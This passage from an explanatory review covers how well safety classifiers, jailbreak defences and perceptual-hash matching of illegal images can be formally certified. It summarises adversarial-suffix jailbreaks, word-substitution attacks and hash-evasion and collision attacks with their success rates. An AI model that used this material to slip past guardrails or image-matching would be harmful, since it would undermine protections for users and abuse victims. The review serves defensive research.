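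The alternative to boxes is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful points as one or more bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how far the cloud extends in each direction. The last layer turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve over z, with mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀΣ_c·w. The threshold τ corresponds to z = ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so the share of the mixture above the threshold is

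P = Σ π_c · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Kezins and colleagues call P a probabilistic certificate.

In the two-number example, a single cloud centred in the box at (1, −0.4), with independent standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.3, gives z a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to z = 1.39, and about 96% of the distribution of z lies above that. The box failed at the same threshold because of one corner, which the cloud still includes but gives little weight.

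### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues built the final regions from all 10,000 harmful items. Every configuration returned SAT for all three models, whether it used one box or several, and at both thresholds they tried for each model. The researchers call the results "safety holes" and mathematical proof that none of the classifiers offers a deterministic guarantee.

The single-box results could have been found without a verifier. Each box runs from the lowest to the highest values among the harmful items, so it contains all of them. The lowest score in the box therefore cannot be higher than the lowest item score. In an appendix, Kezins and colleagues report lowest item scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, well below the main thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. The classifiers already missed items inside the boxes, so the answer had to be SAT. The same would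 be true of any classifier that misses even one of the items used to draw its box.

The paper presents the missed items as confirmation that SAT isn't merely a result of empty space in the boxes. That is fair, but it also means the verifier added nothing a tester wouldn't learn by scoring the 10,000 items and looking at the lowest results. A box drawn only around items the classifier catches would be a more informative test, because SAT would then reveal a weakness between the known examples.

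The clusters come closer to such a test, because HDBSCAN treats isolated points as noise and could have left the missed items out of every box. But the paper reports only one result for each configuration, and that result is SAT if even one box fails. BERT might have passed on several clusters and failed on one. An auditor would want to know which kinds of hate speech were in the boxes that passed.

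Some of the misses may also be debatable. Each item is a prompt and a reply. In one of the two examples that Kezins and colleagues print, the prompt is a list of sexist generalisations and the reply rambles about local news articles. The prompt is clearly hateful and the reply is harmless, so whether a low score is an error depends on whether the classifier is supposed to judge the prompt, the reply or the whole exchange.

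A SAT result, even one from an empty corner, doesn't give anyone a way past the classifier. Kezins and colleagues say they cannot turn a counterexample back into words, and there may be no text that produces it.

### What the percentages measure

The Gaussian certificates' results look more useful. For GPT-2, 90% of the fitted distribution lay above the main threshold, compared with 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Kezins and colleagues chose this threshold to best balance catching harmful items and sparing benign ones. Their "pessimistic" threshold, the lowest score among the 100 harmful test items, is lower than the main one except for Llama, where the two are the same.

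The paper's tables make it possible to set these shares beside what each classifier did with the 100 harmful and 100 benign test items:

| Classifier | Threshold | Share of fitted distribution above it | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100 | 83 |
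| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100 | 3 |

If the fitted distributions were accurate, the third and fourth columns would roughly agree. They do for GPT-2 at the main threshold, but BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful items when the certificate implied 55, and Llama flagged all 100 when the certificate implied 80. Chance doesn't easily explain Llama's gap, because if the test items were drawn at random, a classifier that flags 100 out of 100 very probably catches more than 97% of such items.

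The shape of the curves is a more likely explanation. BERT's certificate uses a single cloud, which in a standard fit has the same average and spread as the data. A share of 55% therefore means that the average harmful item scores barely above the threshold. If most items score a little higher than that average and a minority score far lower, a symmetrical bell curve will get the share wrong. For Llama, the team had to use clouds that ignore correlations between coordinates, because 10,000 items are too few to estimate all the correlations. They warn that this may understate the spread.

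BERT's 100% is also a rounded figure. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so part of it always lies below the threshold. At least one of the harmful items used to fit the curve does fall below it, scoring 0.070 against a threshold of 0.13.

These numbers measure how often the classifier would catch an item drawn at random from the fitted distribution, so even with a better fit they would not show protection against evasion. People who want to get past a classifier try one version after another until one works. Even if 99.9% of the distribution lies above the threshold, they will look for the other 0.1%.

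The last column of the table shows that the classifiers flag more benign items at the thresholds that give higher certificates. BERT reaches 100% only at the lower threshold, where it flags 59 benign items instead of 6. If one post in a hundred were harmful, as in the earlier example, only about one flag in 59 would be correct. GPT-2 gains 8 percentage points at the lower threshold and flags 83 benign items instead of 25. Lowering the threshold always increases the certified share, and a threshold of zero would bring it to 100% for any classifier.

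This makes the share a poor way to compare models. GPT-2 has the highest certificate of the three at the main threshold, but it flags a quarter of the benign items and is the weakest by the usual measure, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. That chance is 82% for GPT-2, 96% for BERT and 99% for Llama.

### Earlier and newer proofs

Neither study seems to have drawn a published reply or replication so far. Chen and colleagues set BERT aside as intractable, but other work is starting to make its verification look more feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports verification of BERT-tiny, a version with two layers and 4.4 million parameters, from the word vectors through to the label. That model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the tests used 100 texts of 8 tokens each.

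The same work extends the method to all 12 blocks of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to check that the model's predicted next word stays the same. But part of the bound comes from measurements. The method doubles these as a safety margin, after calibration to remove cases where the bound had turned out to be wrong. The result is strong evidence about GPT-2, but not a proof like those for the small examples. Nobody appears to have applied the method to toxic content yet.

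Other researchers have changed the classifier instead of the verifier. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes a design called the Safety Polytope, which learns a set of flat boundaries around the representations of safe content. An item counts as unsafe if it falls on the wrong side of at least one boundary, so harmful content can lie in any direction from the safe region and doesn't have to fit into a box. Part of the calculation for z_min would still apply, because if a whole box is on the wrong side of a single boundary, the classifier flags everything in it. This would still not show which texts end up in the box.

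Kezins and colleagues' claim to present the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers is hard to sustain if taken broadly. Chen and colleagues had already certified a toxicity classifier, including its transformer, in 2025, though for online comments rather than chatbot traffic. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the guardrail setting. It certifies that a harmful prompt is still detected when someone changes a limited number of its tokens or adds text at the end.

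The exact calculation by Kezins and colleagues on the last layer of a classifier with 8 billion parameters still seems to be new. But unlike the 2026 boxes, the 2025 certificates cover altered text, which is what someone trying to evade a classifier produces. The earlier guarantees are statistical, with 99% confidence for each prompt separately. Each one requires a million random samples, and a full set of certificates for 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

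## Can random sampling or word deletion give guarantees for large models?

The certificates that needed a million random samples per prompt came from a method called randomized smoothing, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the majority result, and uses the vote counts to calculate how much the input would have to change to reverse that result. This works for a model of any size, including one that a company offers only through an interface. But it requires many model runs per input, and its guarantees for text usually cover changes to only a few words.

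### Noise and a vote

Smoothing is easiest to follow when the input consists of numbers, a case that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out exactly. The method can start from any classifier f that answers "harmful" or "benign", and it builds a second classifier, g. To classify an input x, g adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in x and returns the answer that f gives most often over all possible draws. The guarantee applies to g, so a platform would have to use g.

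Suppose f answers "harmful" for a share p_A of the noisy copies and "benign" for a share p_B. If p_A is the larger share, g will answer "harmful" for every input less than a distance r from x, where

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

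If someone moves x by a distance D, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that f flags 90% of the original cloud, so we have to assume the worst about which inputs it doesn't flag. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, f flags everything up to a flat boundary at right angles to the movement and nothing beyond it. The flagged share then falls to Φ(1.28 − D/σ), which is 61% at D = 0.5 and 50% at D = 0.64. Beyond that distance, g's answer could change. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to models of any size.

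Nobody can run f on every possible draw of noise, so p_A has to be estimated. The verifier runs f on a large sample of noisy copies, counts the votes and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and set the limit so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which is what "with high probability" means here. The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample puts the limit too high, not the share of alterations that get through. If the limit is correct, no alteration within the radius changes g's answer. Someone who certifies 10,000 items this way should allow for about ten false certificates.

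A live system also has to estimate g's answer from a sample, and the procedure abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an alteration just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and force an abstention. A platform would therefore have to hold such items for a moderator, because letting them through would undo the guarantee. Even on unaltered photographs, the procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

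Larger radii require disproportionately more samples. Even if all the copies get the same answer, 1,000 copies certify a radius of only about 2.5σ at this confidence level, and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. If a guardrail classifier needed a twentieth of a second per input, 100,000 runs would take about 83 minutes. Cullen and colleagues note that the runs are independent and can be done in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

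### Hiding, swapping and deleting words

Words are not numbers that one can nudge by 0.3, so the text versions of smoothing use other random changes. RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, hides randomly chosen words behind a blank marker and keeps only s of the n words in a text. If someone has changed d of the words, some random selections will miss all of them. In those cases, the masked copies of the original and the altered text are identical, so f must give both the same answer. The vote for "harmful" can therefore fall by at most

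Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The certificate holds as long as p_A − Δ is more than one half.

For example, suppose that a comment has 20 words, each copy keeps 4 of them, and 95% of the copies get the answer "harmful":

| Words changed | Largest possible fall in the vote | Lowest possible vote for "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 75% |
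| 2 | 37 points | 58% |
| 3 | 51 points | 44% |

The certificate covers replacing any two words with anything, but f has to recognise the comment as harmful from four random words. That may be enough for a rant full of slurs, but probably not for a politely worded insinuation about an ethnic group. Keeping more words doesn't solve this, because a single changed word can lower the vote by s/n. If the copies keep half of the words or more, this bound cannot certify even one change.

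SAFER, which Mao Ye and colleagues published in 2020, makes copies of a text by randomly swapping words for synonyms from a fixed list. The copies stay readable, but the certificate covers only swaps from that list. Neither method covers adding or removing a word.

To cover those changes, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes tokens at random. Its certificates are stated in edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Suppose the method deletes each token with probability ψ, and someone inserts r tokens into a harmful text. With probability ψ^r, the random deletion removes all the inserted tokens, leaving a random copy of the original, so the vote for "harmful" is at least ψ^r·p_A. If someone substitutes r tokens instead, a similar argument gives a lower bound of p_A − 1 + ψ^r. When ψ is 0.9 and p_A is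 0.95, that bound is 54% for five substitutions and 48% for six, so the certificate covers any five edits.

Earlier methods used the same deletion rate for every text. A rate of 90% leaves about 20 tokens of a 200-token text, but only about 2 of a 20-token comment. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts. This makes its guarantee harder to prove, because an edit that changes a text's length also changes its deletion rate. In tests on reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, with 4,000 random copies per certificate, AdaptDel increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier masking and deletion methods, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points.

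Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase may amount to only about five extra edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra edit allowed in a 200-token text multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more.

Edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. Inserting "never" after "They" makes the sentence "They deserve to be beaten" harmless. But if the classifier flags the original with a certificate for one edit, it provably flags the harmless version too.

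### Erase-and-check

A guardrail classifier only needs protection against harmful requests made to look harmless, since hardly anyone tries the reverse. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used this asymmetry to do without a vote. They were responding to attacks that add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it.

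The erase-and-check procedure takes an existing safety filter and a maximum length d. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to its last d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and someone adds a suffix of k tokens, where k is at most d. One version the procedure checks is the altered prompt without its last k tokens, which is P. The filter flags P, so the procedure flags the altered prompt, whatever the suffix contains.

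The certified share of harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered ones, which can be measured without running any attacks. Llama 2, a language model instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so its certified rate is 92% for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. With the same 20-token limit, 97% of 520 safe prompts passed. A trained filter based on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, flagged all 120 harmful test prompts and passed 98% of the safe ones. Without erase-and-check, optimised suffixes of 12 tokens reduced this filter's detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check also works with a filter whose weights are secret, unlike the calculation by Kezins and colleagues.

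The number of checks depends heavily on where the added tokens may go. For an input of 60 tokens, additions included, the counts are:

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | About 1,000 |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | About 56 million |

In the team's own tests of the DistilBERT filter on safe prompts, covering one block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Covering scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

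Each extra check is also another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If every check had an independent false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 6% of safe prompts would fail at least one of 21 checks, and 95% would fail at least one of 1,000. Real checks are far from independent because the shortened versions of a prompt resemble each other. The DistilBERT filter, which the team had also trained on shortened safe prompts, still passed 98% of safe prompts when the block could be anywhere. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell so much that the team stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

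Some false positives follow from the guarantee itself. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" begins with "How do I build a bomb", which a filter should flag. If it does, erase-and-check must also flag the full question, because it cannot treat "shelter" differently from a meaningless suffix.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught more than 90% of the optimised attacks and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it no longer provides a certificate. A developer who mainly cares about known attacks might reasonably prefer it.

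### CluCERT

Later researchers returned to voting, partly because erase-and-check says nothing about changes to the original words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, certify the answers of a large language model when someone replaces words in its input. They need only black-box access and used ChatGPT-3.5 for the certificates. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words in the text by importance and drops the less important ones.
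2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, in which it replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that copies outside it have drifted from the original meaning.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the program calculates a certified number of words from the vote.

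The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school maths problems. RanMASK, with the same shortening step, averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Preparing the copies took about a seventh as long as in an earlier method, mainly because that method used a language model to fill in the hidden words. The confidence level was 95%, so each certificate had up to a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% in the image experiments.

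These radii are small, and they count changes only to the shortened text. Which words the language model keeps depends on the whole text, so changing one word might also change which others it keeps. A radius of two words in the shortened text therefore doesn't guarantee a radius of two words in the original. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. A smaller factor produces larger radii, but they are valid only if the factor is right for every altered text, including texts that someone has chosen to make it wrong.

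In separate tests on film reviews with Vicuna, an open language model, two standard attacks still succeeded 41% and 31% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 52% and 47% against RanMASK. None of these three tasks involves deciding whether content is harmful, so the radii for hate speech or dangerous requests could be quite different.

The system also has to run the classifier on 1,000 copies of every new item to hold the vote. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, that would have meant 500 billion runs a day. A platform could hold the vote only for borderline items, but the guarantee would then cover only those items, and someone could write an item to score outside the borderline range and avoid the vote.

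### Guarantees for the chatbot itself

Other work smooths the language model itself instead of a classifier in front of it. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on attacks that search for effective strings and on attacks that reword the request. The attacks' success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero at any k. The paper therefore makes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This fits the data better, but the value of ε comes from known attacks, and a new attack could succeed more often. The proofs for masking and deletion avoid this weakness because they assume nothing about how an attack works.

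*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that randomly removes words, as masking does, but leaves the fixed instructions around the user's text intact and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, the success rate of one class of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% is a test result for particular attacks and is separate from the certificate, which is a claim about how many words someone may change.

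*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis meant to cover any smoothing defence of this type. Its own method needs only black-box access, so a developer could put it in front of a closed commercial model.

### Paraphrase and translation

Each guarantee stops at the edge of the set of alterations it was built for:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What falls outside it |
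|---|---|---|
| Masking (RanMASK) | Replacing a few words with anything | Adding or removing words |
| Synonym swaps (SAFER) | Swaps from a fixed list | Misspellings, new slang and words missing from the list |
| Deletion, as in Huang and colleagues | A few insertions, deletions or substitutions | Rewrites that need more edits |
| Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues | Added tokens, up to a set length and in set positions | Any change to the original words |
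| CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues | Replacing a few words in the shortened text | Adding or removing words, and edits that change which words survive the shortening |

A paraphrase falls within one of these sets only if it stays close to the original wording. Rewording a 20-word insult can easily change ten words, well beyond the five edits in the deletion example. For the same reason, even a large certified radius for a long post can leave out a loose summary of it.

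Translation changes nearly every token, so a certificate for an English threat does not cover its German translation. The classifier may well flag the German version if its training data included German, but the developer would have to certify that text separately, with another few thousand runs of the model. The new certificate would cover only small edits to that translation.

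## Can the matching of known illegal images be certified?

Matching known illegal images is easier to specify than judging text, because the system only has to recognise altered copies of listed originals. Researchers have proved that one experimental system does this when pixel values change slightly. They have not proved it for cropping or rotation, or for PhotoDNA and PDQ, two systems that platforms use.

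### From picture to match

Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009. More than 70 companies use it, according to Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, and *CaseLinker* (2026) lists Facebook, Twitter and Reddit among them. Microsoft has not disclosed the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps:

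1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 × 26 pixels.
2. It divides the result into 36 overlapping squares.
3. For each square, it adds up how much the brightness rises and falls in the horizontal and vertical directions. This gives four numbers from 0 to 255 per square, or 144 for the whole picture.
4. It measures the distance between these 144 numbers and those of each listed image, and reports a match if any distance is within a threshold.

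The 144 numbers are the perceptual hash. Meta's PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and NeuralHash, which Apple built for a scanning plan it later withdrew, produces a 96-bit one. For these two, the distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ.

In an evasion, an altered copy of a known image no longer matches, which harms the people shown because images of their abuse keep circulating. In a collision, an unrelated image matches, and its owner may lose an innocent picture or be falsely accused of sharing child abuse material. Someone could also cause collisions on purpose to overwhelm the people who review matches.

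A looser threshold prevents more evasions but causes more collisions, and a longer list requires a stricter threshold. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, estimate that a service with millions of items can tolerate at most one false match per ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, nearly one innocent upload in ten would match something on a list of a million.

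### What CertPHash proves about evasion

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ in a way that a verifier can check. Write f(x) for the hash of picture x, D for the distance and Δ for the match threshold. The network is certified against evasion at x if

D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ Δ for every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε.

The largest ε they tested was 8/255, which lets every colour value in the picture move by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

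The verifier uses the interval and linear bounds described earlier to compute a range for each number in the hash. If a number was 40 and its range is 35 to 48, the worst difference is 8. The verifier adds up the worst differences, and the proof succeeds if the total is no more than Δ. For the PhotoDNA version, Δ is 1,800, so the worst differences for the 144 numbers can average at most 12.5.

An ordinary network's ranges are far too wide for certification, so the training objective includes the bounds themselves. The first term minimizes an upper bound on the distance between an altered picture's hash and the hash that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives the original. The second adds a penalty if a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of two different pictures is less than Δ. Without it, the network could satisfy the first term by making all hashes nearly alike. A third term keeps the ranges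 stable early in training, while ε increases from zero to its target.

The table gives the share of 10,000 everyday photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, for which the proof succeeded:

| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| On simulated attacks, up to 8/255 | 99.96% | 97.4% | 40.7% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, for 1/255 | 100% | 100% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
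| CertPHash, for 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Loose bounds can also make proofs fail, so the 0.01% in the second row doesn't mean that nearly every picture can evade that network. But Yang and colleagues also ran attacks that changed pixels by about 9 steps, slightly more than the certificate covers. These attacks succeeded on 69% of pictures against the network trained on simulated attacks and on 1% against CertPHash.

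Researchers are generally not allowed to possess the illegal images these systems detect, so they use substitutes. The photographs in the table come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Yang and colleagues also used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the proof succeeded for 99.9% of images at 8/255. For a more realistic test, they used explicit pictures from NSFW-56K as the material to detect and celebrity portraits from CelebA as the innocent images. The proof succeeded for all 6,000 explicit test pictures at 8/255.

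These certificates apply to the new networks, not to PhotoDNA or PDQ. A platform that wanted the certificates would have to switch to the new hash, and someone with lawful access to the listed images would have to rehash them all.

### Why a list of pictures suits proof

A slight change to a picture can be defined exactly in terms of pixels. Moving every pixel value by a few steps doesn't change what the picture shows, whereas inserting a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Every combination of whole-number pixel values in the permitted range is also a real picture, but a point near a word's vector may not correspond to any word.

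The list is also finite, so an organisation that lawfully holds the listed images could run the verifier on each one and find out which lack a proof. This isn't possible for hateful sentences, because nobody can write them all down. The networks are small as well, because developers want them to run on phones. The one Yang and colleagues used for photographs has 3 million weights, while guardrail classifiers can have billions.

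Matching may also be easier to defend because its attackers have different aims from those who attack classifiers. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that neural perceptual hashes generally withstand attacks better than classifiers do, and attributes this to that difference.

The definition of "the same picture" remains somewhat vague. When Steinebach searched 160,000 COCO photographs for close pairs, one of the closest pairs appeared to come from a series taken within a short time. An investigator might welcome that match, but a strict definition would count it as a collision.

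### The weaker evidence on collisions

To certify against collisions, the verifier starts from a hash and computes a region that contains every picture whose hash would match it. If the regions for two pictures' hashes don't overlap, no picture can match both.

Yang and colleagues report a certified rate of 95.4%, but only for handwritten digits and a four-layer network, because the method couldn't handle the larger network they used for photographs. They also restricted the search to pictures within 96 steps per pixel of each digit, and compared only digits in the test set. The result therefore gives little indication of how often a holiday photograph would match a listed image.

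Two later retests suggest that collisions are a serious problem. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 5.9% of unrelated image pairs matched under the PhotoDNA version of CertPHash, and 100% under the PDQ version. At 5.9%, an innocent picture would match about 59 entries on a list of 1,000.

Entropy measurements in *RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, help explain the 100%. A bit's entropy is 1 if the bit is set for exactly half of the pictures and 0 if it never varies. Over 1,000 photographs, the bits of the original PDQ averaged 1.00, but those of the CertPHash version trained for 8/255 averaged 0.43. The probability that two random pictures differ on a given bit is at most half the bit's entropy, so the average distance between two photographs is at most 256 × 0.43 / 2, or about 55 bits. Yang and colleagues count any distance up to 90 bits as a match,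 so a typical pair of unrelated photographs would match, and the hash rarely misses an altered copy because it matches almost any picture.

Both retests warrant caution because the two teams overlap and propose competing methods. Yang and colleagues also reported certificates for the PDQ version only on digits, so photographs may be a poor test of it. In their own tests of the PhotoDNA version on photographs, they found almost no false matches, but they used the threshold that best separated the pictures instead of the fixed threshold of 1,800.

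### Cropping, rotation and compression

Cropping even a few rows shifts the rest of the picture, so a pixel that showed dark hair may now show a white wall. That change is much larger than 8 steps, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on cropped, rotated and compressed copies and tested them on such edits, but didn't prove any guarantee for them.

One test measured the chance that an edited copy is closer to its original than an unrelated picture is. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, the chance was 98% for CertPHash, 93% for PhotoDNA, 92% for PDQ and 84% for NeuralHash. CertPHash scored over 99% when cropping left more than 48 of the 64 pixels on each side, but 84% when it left 32. On the explicit pictures, compression made almost no difference, while mirroring reduced the score to between 72% and 76%.

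Such averages don't show how a system performs when false matches must be extremely rare. When one comparison in ten million gave a false match, the best method that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested recognised 75.5% of altered images.

Steinebach's results for PhotoDNA show the trade-off. He edited 2,000 pictures of cheerleaders in similar poses, each 400 pixels on its longer side, and counted how many edited copies still matched their originals. He calculates distance with a different formula from Yang and colleagues, so his thresholds can't be compared with their threshold of 1,800.

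| Threshold | Heavy JPEG compression | 4 rows and columns cropped | 9 cropped | 19 cropped | Pictures that match an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

Steinebach recommends a threshold between 150 and 175, or lower for a large database. This setting works well for compressed copies but misses many copies with nine rows and columns removed. He also doubts a claim, which he attributes to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, that PhotoDNA gives fewer than one false positive in a trillion and misses under 2% of copies.

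Jiang and colleagues claim that their modified PDQ, which spreads information about the picture more evenly across the bits, handles ordinary cropping and rotation better than both the original PDQ and the CertPHash version. Their version has no certificate yet, and they describe certifying it as future work.

### Smoothing an existing hash

In August, Sun and colleagues presented DualShield, a defence that works with existing neural hashes and needs no retraining. It applies randomized smoothing to the match itself, adding noise to both the listed picture and the upload before each comparison. The certificate covers changes to the upload up to a Euclidean distance of about 0.3.

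That is a small distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 64 × 64 colour picture by just 1/255 already amounts to a distance of 0.43. The weakest attacks in the team's tests had a budget of 40, more than a hundred times the certified radius. DualShield still stopped nearly all of them, so its measured protection extends well beyond that radius.

Across eight hashes and three attack budgets, DualShield reduced the average success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. But for a hash called SSCD, the share of copies missed after ordinary edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6%.

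Part of the protection also depends on altering each picture invisibly before anyone publishes it. A photographer could do that, but the first copy of an abuse image comes from the offender. The more relevant figure for illegal images is therefore the white-box success rate with smoothing alone, which was 43.8%. Smoothing also requires noisy versions of the listed picture, but a platform usually has only the picture's hash, so whoever lawfully holds the picture would have to prepare the hashes of those versions in advance.

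### How fragile are the hashes in use?

Researchers disagree about how easily people can evade the existing hashes. McKeown and Buchanan (2023) noted that the hashes had received little public evaluation, even against ordinary edits. Madden and colleagues concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all show "notable robustness" to deliberate attacks, and argued that earlier studies had given attackers unrealistic freedom.

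Their attacker has black-box access, about 5,000 queries per picture and a limit on visible distortion. An evasion counts only if at least 30% of the hash bits change. On 100 photographs, the best attack succeeded 92% of the time against PhotoDNA, 28% against NeuralHash and 1% against PDQ. All attempts to reach a chosen target hash, which a deliberate collision requires, failed. The PDQ result supports their conclusion, but it is hard to describe PhotoDNA as robust when the attack succeeded 92% of the time.

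Earlier studies set looser limits on attackers. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) evaded PhotoDNA for 90% of pictures, but Madden and colleagues point out that this took 30,000 queries and twice the distortion their own study permits. They also cite an attack on PDQ that succeeded 73% of the time but took up to 8 million queries.

Access to the hash function matters at least as much. In tests by Sun and colleagues, attacks on unprotected NeuralHash succeeded 100% of the time with white-box access and 35% of the time with black-box access. Madden and colleagues assume black-box access because companies keep their algorithms secret. This assumption is weak for PDQ, which Meta has published, and for older versions of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which outsiders have extracted.

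The results also depend on how success is defined. Madden and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes at least 30% of the hash. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 20 bits for NeuralHash, or 21% of the hash, so a picture could exceed that threshold without counting as a success for Madden and colleagues. For PDQ, the threshold is 90 bits, or 35%, so the 30% rule is easier to meet.

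A limit of 5,000 queries is plausible when the hash runs on a company's server, because the company can count uploads. If the hash runs on the user's phone, the user can try as many pictures as they like. Prokos and colleagues were considering this setting when they judged existing hashes "likely insufficiently robust". *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) expresses "serious doubts" about large-scale scanning on users' devices, after finding exact collisions in NeuralHash and near-collisions in PhotoDNA at lower thresholds than previously reported.

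## What does a certificate leave unproved, and can testing fill the gap?

A valid certificate can still protect very little. The region it covers may contain hardly any real text, the certified answer may be wrong, or the specification may leave out the harm that matters. A certificate may also be invalid because the program that issued it has a bug.

### Regions with hardly any text in them

Turning text into vectors is usually called embedding. Every sentence has a vector, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. They also use the term when a model places sentences with different meanings close together. In both cases, the difficulty is that nobody can look at a region of vectors and list the sentences in it.

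To find out how much real text such regions contain, the team used two sets of questions. In one, people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and in the other they ask for medical advice. A program produced rewordings by adding typos, dropping or repeating words and, for the medical questions, rephrasing whole sentences. The team then compared the share of regions that a verifier could prove with the share of rewordings that fell inside the regions:

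| Regions | Machine questions: regions proved | Machine questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny box around each question | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| A box ten times as wide around each question | 0% | 38.5% | 5% | 28.5% |
| One large box for all the questions | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

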